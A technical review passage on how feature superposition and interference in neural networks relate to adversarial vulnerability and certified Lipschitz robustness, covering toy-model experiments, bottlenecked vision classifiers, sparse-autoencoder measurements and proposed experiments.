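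Nobody appears to have published better figures for a deterministic certificate since LipNeXt in January 2026. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a Lipschitz network with random components that certified 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 26.1% for a randomized-smoothing baseline. Its guarantee applies to the average score over the randomness, and the deterministic methods it was compared with were LOT and SLL, so the paper doesn't show how it compares with LipNeXt. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) still named randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for input changes measured by Euclidean distance.

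All such figures are valid only if the computer calculates the bound correctly, and the SLL error was not an isolated case. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of GloRo, a well-known certified training method, found exploitable flaws in its published code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though attacks within that radius succeeded. They also caution that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the entire pipeline.

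### What an orthogonal layer does to features

An orthogonal matrix preserves angles as well as lengths. If the columns of W are feature directions and Q is an orthogonal layer, the directions after the layer are the columns of QW, and their Gram matrix is

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW

Every overlap, the coherence and each D_i stay the same. Three features that enter at 120° to one another leave at 120°. In this sense a certified network can have perpendicular weight columns in every layer while its features remain in superposition throughout.

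Nearly orthogonal layers behave almost like orthogonal ones. If all the singular values of a layer lie between 0.95 and 1, the inner product of two unit-length feature directions changes by less than 0.1. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi describe the general principle that a nearly distance-preserving map passes the structure of its input on to its output.

A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can create superposition and still have a Lipschitz constant of 1. For example, the matrix of shrunken spokes has two perpendicular rows of length 1, and it turns three perpendicular features into three overlapping ones.

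The non-linear steps can increase or decrease overlaps. For example, taking the absolute value of the first coordinate makes the opposite activation vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71) perpendicular, but it makes the perpendicular vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) identical. Both the orthogonal layers and the absolute value have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound is the same whether the network separates its features or merges them. Feature overlap can therefore reduce the certified radius only by reducing the margin.

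### Missing measurements

Whether certified networks have less feature interference than others is therefore an empirical question, and nobody appears to have measured it. The closest evidence comes from networks without certificates. Cisse and colleagues counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 99% of the variance of the activations. In the fourth hidden layer of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, this took 0.5% of the 2,048 dimensions, or about ten, after ordinary training and 56% after Parseval training. Adversarial training also improved robustness, but the activations needed only 0.4% of the dimensions. Parseval training left far more room for perpendicular features, but we can't tell how crowded the features were without knowing how many the network stored.

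*How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) examined networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. On CIFAR-10, almost all the methods it tested for explaining predictions gave more consistent results on these networks than on a ResNet-18. More consistent explanations could be a sign of less interference, but the study did not measure overlaps between features.

Other researchers have measured interference or superposition in networks without certificates. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined adversarially trained toy models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study how superposition relates to adversarial robustness.

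In a certified network, overlaps would be easiest to measure first in the last layer, since its class directions are known. The largest LipNeXt model has 5,792 channels for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so all its class directions could be perpendicular, which is impossible in the 512 dimensions of ResNet-18. The gains from greater width might come partly from reduced interference, or just from having more parameters. Measuring the overlaps as the width grows, with the number of parameters held fixed, would help separate these explanations.

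## Controlled experiments in toy models

In a toy network, researchers choose the features themselves and can read every overlap between them from the weights. They can also make the features more crowded and measure how the damage from attacks changes. In the main experiments of this kind, attacks generally did more damage when features were more crowded. These experiments measured vulnerability to attacks but did not compute a certified radius.

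### Sparsity as a control

Elhage and colleagues controlled crowding indirectly, by varying the sparsity S of the input features. In their reconstruction networks, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), each input feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When most features are active, the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions, each in its own dimension. As S rises, features seldom occur together, so interference adds less to the average loss and the network stores more features. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the number of features per dimension rose with sparsity but plateaued at 1 and again at 2, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

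Elhage and colleagues then attacked such networks by changing inputs by up to a tenth of the average input length. They tried the directions given by the rows of G and kept the most harmful one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice.

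In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks at increasing sparsity, lowering the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.1. With the attack Elhage and colleagues used, features per dimension and vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because only sparsity varied across the networks, and any two quantities that rise steadily with sparsity will correlate strongly.

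Gorton and Lewis also suspected that this attack was too weak, because it maximises the change in one output while the loss adds up the squared errors across all outputs. For their main results, they added a little noise to the input to get around ReLUs that output zero, then took one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Vulnerability again rose with crowding, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

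Gorton and Lewis's printed formula for features per dimension mistakenly divides ‖W‖_F² by n, which in their notation is the number of features (100). Elhage and colleagues divide by the number of hidden dimensions, which is 20 here. With 100 features of length about 1, the printed formula gives at most about 1, yet Gorton and Lewis treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition. Dividing by 20 gives values from 1 to about 5, which fits that interpretation. The correlation of 0.99 is unaffected because the two formulas differ only by a constant factor.

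A more serious problem is that sparsity changes the test as well as the network, because each of the 30 networks is tested on different inputs and sparser inputs are shorter. With 100 features, the typical input length drops from about 5.8 to 1.8 across the series, so an attack limited to 10% of that length shrinks from 0.58 to 0.18. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the inputs differ, but argue that this should hide part of the effect, because sparse inputs leave more ReLUs at zero and so give an attacker less to exploit. That is plausible, but testing all 30 networks on the same inputs with attacks of the same length would have addressed the problem better.

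### Comparison with the gain formula

For evenly spread features of length 1, the gain formula bounds the change in one output by √(n/m) times the length of the input change, where n/m is the number of features per dimension. The loss squares errors, so the damage through one output should grow in proportion to n/m. This matches what Elhage and colleagues found with an attack aimed at one output at a time, but only in the shape of the curve, because the formula assumes an attack of fixed length and ignores the damage to other outputs.

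The formula does not predict the dip at opposite pairs, since it gives a gain of 1.41 for a pair and only 1.22 for the less crowded three spokes. The signs of the overlaps explain part of the dip. In an opposite pair, only one of the two readings can be positive, so without a positive offset the ReLU sets at least one output to zero. In a pentagon, neighbouring features overlap positively, so an attacker can raise several outputs at once. Starting from an empty input with no offsets, the worst change of length ε causes a total squared error of 1.5ε² for the spokes, 2ε² for opposite pairs and 3.3ε² for the pentagon. The coefficients for the spokes and opposite pairs equal their number of features per dimension, while the pentagon's is well above its 2.5 features per dimension.

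So the damage should rise faster once a network moves beyond pairs, but this does not explain why it would fall as the network approaches them. Irregular layouts might explain the fall. The number of features per dimension sets only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, and evenly spread directions reach that limit. A network that has formed only some of its pairs may therefore be more vulnerable than a slightly more crowded one that has formed all of them. Gorton and Lewis left the dip as an open question, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

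### Adversarial training of toy networks

Adversarial training can change crowding without changing the data. Elhage and colleagues tried it briefly and found that it reduced superposition, but they needed attacks of 80% of the input length to remove superposition entirely. Gorton and Lewis trained a second series of networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, with attacks of 10% of the input length. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the originals and were less vulnerable to attack.

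This result avoids the main weakness of the sparsity experiment because both networks in each comparison learned from equally sparse inputs, but it does not isolate the effect of crowding because adversarial training can change every weight and offset. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their crowding would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some layouts are less vulnerable than others at the same level of superposition. The exact radii calculated earlier support this, since reversing one spoke shrank the radius without changing the number of features per dimension. The offsets could also contribute to robustness by keeping inactive outputs at zero, and no measure of overlap includes them.

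Gorton and Lewis also plotted WᵀW for a robust and a non-robust network, and reported about twice the mean off-diagonal interference in the non-robust one. This could mean that the stored features overlap less in the robust network, or just that it stores fewer of them. An ignored feature has a column of zeros in W, which adds zeros to WᵀW and lowers the mean. Storing 42 features instead of 60 would about halve the number of nonzero pairs, even if the remaining overlaps stayed the same size.

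Elimadi found that adversarially trained networks drop more features. He used the same sizes as Gorton and Lewis and four values of S between 0.78 and 0.90, a range he chose because the effect appears consistently there. He reports that the features the networks kept had total interference near −1, and interprets this as a preference for opposite pairs. But the total is a sum of signed overlaps, and it equals −1 for any set of unit directions that sum to zero. The three spokes and the pentagon both meet this condition, so a total near −1 does not show that the features form opposite pairs.

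In another experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity. With his settings, the attacks had a length of about 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily overwrite it. The experiment shows that a network drops features that an attacker can overwrite, which reduces crowding for a reason that has little to do with overlap.

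The effect of adversarial training may also be specific to small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training can increase the number of features in trained image classifiers when the network has enough capacity.

### Features of unequal importance

Gorton and Lewis gave every feature equal importance in the loss. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (2026) also tested unequal importance. The study trained 24 reconstruction networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions, at eight levels of sparsity. In a third of the networks, all features were equally important, and in the rest, importance fell geometrically from the first feature to the last. The attack was a single gradient step of fixed relative size. The statistics include only the 19 networks that stored enough features.

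When all features were equally important, the level of superposition explained 82% of the variation in the loss under attack (R² = 0.82). Across all the networks pooled together, it explained only 11%, and the single worst overlap in a network explained only 19%. Networks with features of unequal importance gave the most important feature much more room, so it had far less interference than a typical feature. Neither an average over all features nor the single worst overlap reflects this difference.

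This result matters more for real networks than the correlation of 0.99, since their features are unlikely to be equally important. It is consistent with the gain formula, which gives a separate value for each feature. A next step would be to weight each feature's squared gain by its importance and test whether the total predicts the damage.

### A classifier with a known true label

Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task in which the true label can be recomputed after an attack. With photographs, a person has to judge whether the altered picture still shows the same thing. In the artificial task, the input contains a group of numbers for each of k classes, and the true label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and computes k scores from them. An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction but not the recomputed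 true label.

The first experiment compared the direction of attacks with the direction that Proposition 1 derives from the weights. Projected gradient descent does not use the overlaps, but its changes closely matched that direction. The mean cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions. With offsets and a ReLU added to the scores, the similarity was 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes. Attacks that don't use exact gradients matched less closely. For 90 classes, one that estimates gradients from small differences reached 0.79, and one that relies on random search reached 0.55.

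A linear network should produce high cosines because the gradient of each score difference is the same at every input. High cosines confirm that the attack finds the best direction, but the formula for that direction also holds without superposition. Shi and colleagues similarly write that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

A better test of the mechanism keeps the width fixed and removes one class's overlap with the others. Stevinson and colleagues did this by forcing that class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as expected from the overlaps. This shows that attacks use overlapping features, but not how much robustness the network would gain without the overlap.

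### Transfer between networks

An attack transfers if it was built for one network but also fools another. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves every overlap, and therefore the best attack, unchanged, so two networks with the same overlaps should share their weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the overlaps were by changing which inputs tend to be active together. They trained ten networks per condition from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs. The middle column gives the correlation between the two networks' overlaps, for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

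| Inputs | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes active together | 0.92 | 98% |

This toy result ties attacks more closely to the particular pattern of overlaps than the others do, because every condition has the same degree of crowding. However, the conditions use different test inputs. When neighbouring classes are active together, the leading classes may have more similar sums, and the smaller margins could make attacks transfer more easily regardless of the overlaps.

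Stevinson and colleagues also give a small example in which crowding and rank stay the same but the best attack changes. Two class directions are perpendicular, and a third lies at 45 degrees to the first, on one side of it or the other. The two layouts have the same absolute overlaps and differ only in the sign of one overlap. In the first layout, the third class plays no part in an attack from class 1 to class 2, while in the second it contributes more than either of them. If only class 1 is active, with strength 1, the exact formula shows that class 2 overtakes class 1 at a distance of 0.707 in the first layout and 0.5 in the second.

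### More classes per dimension

When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks of each tested size produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the prediction also altered the true label. Stevinson and colleagues then kept the width m fixed and added classes. The table shows accuracy under attacks of size 0.2.

| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
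|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| m = 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

(The values for one class per dimension are below 100% even though no attack met the stricter definition of success. Plain accuracy also counts inputs that the network already got wrong, and may count those whose true label the attack changed.)

Accuracy falls steadily at both widths, but adding classes also makes the task harder because the two largest sums tend to be closer together. Even a network without superposition would therefore have smaller margins. The number of classes cannot explain the whole decline, however, because accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. The wider network also has more weights, but the results for one class per dimension show that extra width does not always help.

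Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The sufficiency claim is too strong as a general statement. As shown earlier, m + 1 classes spread evenly in m dimensions are in superposition, but their interference does not change the ranking of the scores. Such a network predicts the true label for every input, so it has no adversarial examples by the strict definition. The table omits this case because it goes from one class per dimension directly to two. Testing it would be informative and take little compute.

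### Combining unrelated features

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, an undated draft from the security company NCC Group, Wilkinson and Anley built unusual inputs, whereas the experiments so far look for small changes to an input. They trained a handwritten digit classifier with two branches. The first branch computes up to 128 features and classifies the digit from them. The second compresses the same features into 2 dimensions, recovers them with the same weights and a ReLU, and feeds them to the same final layer. The first branch reached 95.81% accuracy, and the second reached 94.34% while storing nearly 40 features in its two dimensions.

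In this plane, the features for the digit 5 lay between those for 0 and 3. Wilkinson and Anley therefore added an image that strongly activates a 0 feature to one that strongly activates a 3 feature. The second branch confidently classified the result as a 5, while the first branch weakly favoured 3. A crude drawing that combined a 3 and a 0, using only purely black or white pixels, had the same effect.

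Both branches receive the same input and the same features, so the compression into two dimensions must cause the difference between them. Few of the other experiments isolate superposition this well. But Wilkinson and Anley show only a couple of hand-made images and report no success rate. The images are also not small changes to a valid digit, so a certified radius around a normal 3 or 0 would not cover them.

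They also asked whether overlaps would still matter in larger spaces. In reconstruction networks with independent features, they found each feature's largest positive overlap with another feature, measured how many degrees short of perpendicular the two directions were, and averaged the results. As the network grew, the average first shrank to about 8 degrees, an overlap of 0.14. Between 256 and 512 dimensions it rose again to about 12 degrees, or 0.21, and the researchers have no compelling explanation for this. These overlaps are roughly three to four times the coherence of 0.05 assumed in the earlier example of a certificate with 20 active outputs, so that example may have been optimistic.

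In a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features for the language model Gemma 2, the average feature's largest overlap with another feature was 0.49, and its 27th largest was 0.25. Wilkinson and Anley calculate that four of those 27 features together could make an absent feature appear present. Some of these overlaps are probably between features with related meanings, and nobody has yet shown that an attacker could activate the right four at once.

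### Certified radii for the same networks

For the linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the formula gives the exact radius with very little computation. The standard certificate that Brau and colleagues describe can be computed from just the scores and the spectral norm of W_dW_e. Nobody appears to have published either value for these networks.

The next table uses idealised layouts to give an idea of what to expect. It assumes one input number per class, class directions spread evenly around a circle (or perpendicular, for two classes), and a single active class with strength 1. The last column repeats the measured accuracies for m = 2.

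| Classes in 2 dimensions | Exact radius | Certificate from L | Accuracy under attack of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 98.7% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 75.8% |
| 6 | 0.289 | 0.118 | 31.0% |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.052 | 11.1% |

The exact radius and the measured accuracy fall together. With eight classes the radius drops below 0.2, so an attack of Euclidean length 0.2 could change the prediction for every input of this kind. The experimental results roughly match this. The agreement can only be approximate because real inputs vary in strength and often activate several classes.

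The certified radius shrinks by a factor of nearly 14, compared with less than 4 for the exact radius. If trained networks behave like these layouts, crowding would reduce certified robust accuracy more than accuracy under attack. They may not, because training can produce uneven layouts, where the gap between the two radii could be larger or smaller.

The measurement has to account for changes to the true label. In the two-class network, the true label changes at a distance of 0.707, where the second class has the larger sum, so a larger radius would be a mistake. Dividing each network's exact radius by this distance gives 0.71 for four classes, 0.41 for six and 0.27 for eight, which is a cleaner measure of how much superposition reduces robustness. The reconstruction networks have no classes, so they need a different criterion, such as the size of the smallest input change that moves a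 feature's output across a chosen threshold. The gain formula gives a lower bound on that size directly from the weights.

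## Measurements in trained image classifiers

Nobody has a full list of the features in a trained image classifier, so researchers measure substitutes that they expect to vary with superposition. Three studies have examined how such substitutes relate to attacks or adversarial training. Stevinson and colleagues measured the overlaps between class directions, and Gorton and Lewis measured a sparse autoencoder's error in reconstructing a layer's activations. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues counted the features in use. Their results and those of Gorton and Lewis seem to conflict on whether robust networks have less superposition. None of the three studies computed certified radii.

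### The pattern of an attack

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a linear bottleneck of width m between the network's final activations and the class scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they trained five networks at each of the widths 2, 3, 5 and 10. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255.

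They described each successful attack by two lists of numbers, with one entry per class. Suppose the attack δ changes the prediction from class s to class t. The latent profile comes only from the class directions:

r_c = w_cᵀ(w_t − w_s)

It gives the effect on each score of moving the bottleneck activations straight from the direction of s towards that of t. The input-space profile comes from the pixels:

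a_c = g_cᵀδ

Here g_c is the gradient of class c's score with respect to the pixels, so a_c is roughly how much the attack changes that score. Stevinson and colleagues correlated the two lists, leaving out s and t because any successful attack lowers one class's score and raises the other's. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the class directions.

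The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Interference is the mean absolute cosine between class directions.

| Width m | Interference | Correlation of profiles | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell on the other datasets, for example from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100 as the width grew from 20 to 100. Poor accuracy at narrow widths does not explain the trend, because a ResNet-50 with the same kind of bottleneck classified at least 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at every width, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

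### Why the correlation falls

Part of this decline follows from the chain rule. Let J be the Jacobian of the m bottleneck activations with respect to the pixels. Then g_c = Jᵀw_c, and

a_c = w_cᵀ(Jδ)

An attack therefore affects every score through a single movement Jδ of the bottleneck activations. The two profiles agree when this movement points roughly along w_t − w_s, and in a plane it has few other ways to go. Suppose the class directions are evenly spread and the movement is random, except that it must favour t over s. Over all ten classes, the average correlation would then be 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.38 in five. The measured values of 0.89 and 0.59 are well above this, so the attacks do follow the class directions. (The comparison is approximate because the published figures leave out s and t.)

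At width 10, there may be almost no pattern to find. When ten directions are spread as evenly as possible, every pair has an overlap of −1/9. Each uninvolved class then overlaps equally with s and t, so its entry in the latent profile is zero. The overlaps in this layout also do not change the ranking of the scores. The measured interference of 0.12 is close to this layout's 0.11.

The interference values mostly reflect the width. Ten directions evenly spaced around a circle have a mean absolute cosine of 0.61, the same value the transformers had at width 2. At that width, ResNet-50 had 0.60 and MLP-Mixer, a third architecture, had 0.61. Both had 0.12 at width 10.

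Training affects which classes are neighbours. Networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes similarly, with "cat" near "dog". But when Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a published transformer, already trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10, its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that changed from run to run. Its accuracy was close to 100%. They suggest that the shared arrangement comes from classes that a network cannot easily distinguish. If so, measurements on weak classifiers may not apply to strong ones.

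### Interference and accuracy under attack

Interference in the table falls fivefold, but accuracy under attack rises only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The rise disappears among images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Of these, it still classified 20% correctly under attack at width 2, and about 15% at widths 5 and 10. The images that the narrowest network gets right may be unusually easy, so this does not show that interference helps. But the results provide no evidence that less interference between class directions makes a network more robust.

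Stevinson and colleagues used the same results to argue against the alternative explanation that a narrow bottleneck makes a network weaker in general. Accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, in step with accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack did not follow this pattern, so they concluded that it depends on something other than capacity. Their conclusion is reasonable, but accuracy under attack did not follow interference either.

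The experiment has two limits. The attack succeeded on most images at every width, so it may have hidden differences that a weaker attack would show. The bottleneck also changes only the end of the network, while the earlier layers determine how far a change in the pixels can move the bottleneck activations. Those layers may have their own interference, which the experiment did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, so a network that stays vulnerable with little overlap between its classes does not contradict their claim.

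They also found the attack pattern without a bottleneck. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to confine a network's activations to fewer dimensions. As they strengthened it, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in a 384-dimensional layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities. This remains a conjecture, because they measured how attacks are structured, not how many succeed. The correlation also tends to rise in fewer dimensions for the geometric reason above.

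Even a perfect correlation would not determine a safe radius. If the class directions stay the same and every earlier gradient becomes ten times larger, the correlation stays the same, but an attacker needs to change the input only about a tenth as much.

### Reconstruction by sparse autoencoders

Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one by ordinary training and three by adversarial training with attacks of Euclidean length 1, 3 and 5. On the outputs of each network's four main stages, they trained sparse autoencoders that keep only the 8, 16 or 32 largest entries. At each of these settings, the activations of more robust networks had a lower reconstruction error. (Gorton and Lewis list stage widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of ResNet-50. ResNet-18's run from 64 to 512.)

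Gorton and Lewis interpret the autoencoder's lower error as a sign of less superposition, for three reasons. With less superposition, a layer of fixed size stores fewer features, so the autoencoder has fewer to learn. Fewer features are also active on each image. And when feature directions are less crowded, the autoencoder is less likely to mistake one strong feature for several others or to leave out weak ones. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no other hypothesis for what could lower the error.

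An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on how many features are active together, as well as on how much they overlap. For example, a layer with 100 perpendicular features, all active on every image, has no superposition, and neither does a layer with only eight such features. An autoencoder that keeps eight entries can reconstruct the second layer exactly but will usually do badly on the first. More generally, activations are easier to reconstruct if most of their variance lies in a few directions. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations of each network, which removes differences in scale but not in how strongly the neurons vary together.

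Some evidence suggests that adversarial training concentrates the variance in this way. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) made a similar comparison in the small language model GPT-2. He continued training one copy of the pretrained model normally and another against attacks on its word embeddings. With autoencoders of equal size and sparsity, the reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained copy. Its variance also fell off more steeply from one principal direction to the next, and stronger adversarial training made the fall-off steeper still. Elimadi uses this result to show that the simpler representation is not an artefact of the autoencoders. However, the steeper fall-off could also explain the lower error without any change in feature overlap. Comparing autoencoders on networks with matched variance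 spectra would help separate the two explanations.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on attacked images. In the last stage, the average was 126 on unaltered images, 128 under a single-step attack and 351 under projected gradient descent. The increase under projected gradient descent would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more features to represent any unusual activation vector. Random noise would be a useful control, and Stevinson and colleagues included it in an exploratory analysis of another vision model.

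Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a trained network. They instead changed robustness through adversarial training and observed the representation. Even with a perfect measure of superposition, this experiment could only have shown an effect of adversarial training. It does not test whether reducing superposition makes such a network more robust.

### Counting the features in use

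Bereska and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring the error. For each autoencoder feature i, they computed its share p_i of the total activity over many images. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If four features have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the paper's measure of superposition.

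Elhage and colleagues had linked superposition to adversarial vulnerability, and Bereska and colleagues took this to predict that adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. They tested the prediction on networks of different sizes and on tasks with 2 to 10 classes. The results for small networks in the first four rows come from MNIST, and those in the first two rows also come from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

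| Setting | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, 2 classes | up to twice as many |
| Small networks, 10 classes | up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer with 8 units or filters | fewer, for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer with 512 units or 64 filters | more, even with 10 classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | up to four times as many |

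When Bereska and colleagues cut ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the growth in the deep layers disappeared. They conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while a network without it has to drop some. Elimadi's toy networks, which dropped features under adversarial training, fit the second case because they had 100 features for 20 dimensions.

Some results do not fit the general pattern. With three classes, mild adversarial training often increased the count, while stronger training reduced it. Some two-class networks also had lower counts than three-class ones. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for either result. Because the count depends on the autoencoder, they advise using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

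### What the count leaves out

These results are strong evidence that robust networks do not always use fewer features. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that overlap causes vulnerability, because the shares p_i contain no information about angles. For example, reversing one of the three spokes shrinks the exact radius but leaves F at 3 if the three features are equally active.

A rising count does not imply that features overlap. The growth figures compare each layer with the same layer after ordinary training. If a layer of 512 neurons went from 100 effective features to 400, all 400 could still be perpendicular. A count above the number of neurons does imply overlap if the autoencoder's features are real, but it doesn't show whether the overlaps are harmful.

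The two autoencoder studies may be consistent. Bereska and colleagues found reductions when the task was hard for the network's size, and separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes is hard for a ResNet-18. Their own ResNet-18 had to separate only the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so it may have had spare capacity that Gorton and Lewis's network lacked.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions in the same network. Suppose a layer has ten equally active features, with five active on each image, and after adversarial training it has forty, with one active on each image. The effective number of features rises from 10 to 40, which indicates more superposition, but the error of an autoencoder that keeps one entry falls from a large value to almost zero, which indicates less. Computing both measures on the same networks would show how often this happens and requires no new theory.

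Shi and colleagues conclude from the three studies only that controlled examples connect shared directions to vulnerability, and that it remains unresolved how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks. The bottleneck experiment deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it changed the overlaps in trained networks and also measured accuracy under attack, which stayed nearly flat.

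### The missing comparison with certified radii

No published study appears to have measured both feature interference and certified radii in the same trained networks. It is therefore unknown whether one predicts the other, except in the linear and idealised cases that a formula covers.

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) reduce an image to a few numbers, using either principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse variant in which each number depends on only some of the pixels. For a linear classifier applied to these numbers, they derive the same exact radius as for the linear bottleneck. They argue that sparsity enlarges this radius by shrinking the relevant norms.

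For Euclidean changes, the argument that sparsity improves robustness does not account for interference. The rows of an ordinary PCA matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. In the sparse version defined by Steunou and colleagues, the rows also have length 1 but may overlap, which can only raise the norm. Two rows with an overlap of ½ already give a norm of 1.22. Sparsity could still help for some classifiers, or when the attacker may alter every pixel by a fixed amount. In experiments with a small non-linear network after the projection, Steunou and colleagues found the sparse version more robust to attack, but sparsity and overlap both differ between the two methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

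A direct test would use networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, since their certificates are tight enough to be informative. Researchers could fix the ten class directions before training and let the rest of the network adapt. They should keep the width of the last layer constant, because changing it would affect capacity as well as overlap. Ten dimensions allow very different layouts of the class directions. The last column below gives the largest radius that the class-direction certificate allows for the worst-placed class when the final activations have length 1.

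| Ten class directions | Mean absolute overlap | Coherence | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Evenly spread, every overlap −1/9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Five opposite pairs | 0.11 | 1 | 0.71 |
| One pair overlapping by 0.9, others perpendicular | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Evenly spaced around a circle | 0.61 | 1 | 0.31 |

Neither measure of interference ranks these layouts correctly. A single close pair lowers the upper limit on certified radius surprisingly little, because the network can learn activations that point away from the neighbouring class. Around a circle, every class has neighbours on both sides, so activations that point away from one neighbour point towards the other. A trained network's certified radii may fall far below these upper limits for reasons unrelated to the last layer. If its radii hardly differed between layouts, something other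 than interference between class directions would be limiting them.

Researchers should assign classes to directions at random. In ordinary training, "cat" and "dog" overlap because they look alike, and their images would have small margins even without the overlap. Comparing classes within an existing certified network would be faster but would have the same problem. Each assignment needs several networks, since one network gives only one value of interference, even with thousands of test images. For each image, the researchers should record the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack, to see whether interference predicts both or only the attack size.

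The same design could extend to earlier layers, using autoencoder features instead of classes and penalizing overlaps between those features during training. The results would be harder to interpret, because the features are estimates and the penalty could change how many of them the network learns.

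## How reliably interference can be measured

A certificate that depends on the overlap between feature directions needs a proven upper bound on that overlap, because an underestimate can inflate the certified radius, just as an underestimated Lipschitz constant does. Researchers can compute the inner products of class directions from the weights to within rounding error. In earlier layers, however, the directions are only estimates, and researchers have no list of true features to check them against.

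### From an estimated direction to a bound

If two estimated directions are perpendicular and each has a cosine of at least c with its true feature, the cosine between the true features can still be as high as 2c√(1 − c²), or as high as 1 if c is below 0.71.

| Cosine between estimate and true feature | Angle | Largest possible true overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46° | 1 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.96 |
| 0.927 | 22° | 0.69 |
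| 0.99 | 8° | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | 3° | 0.09 |

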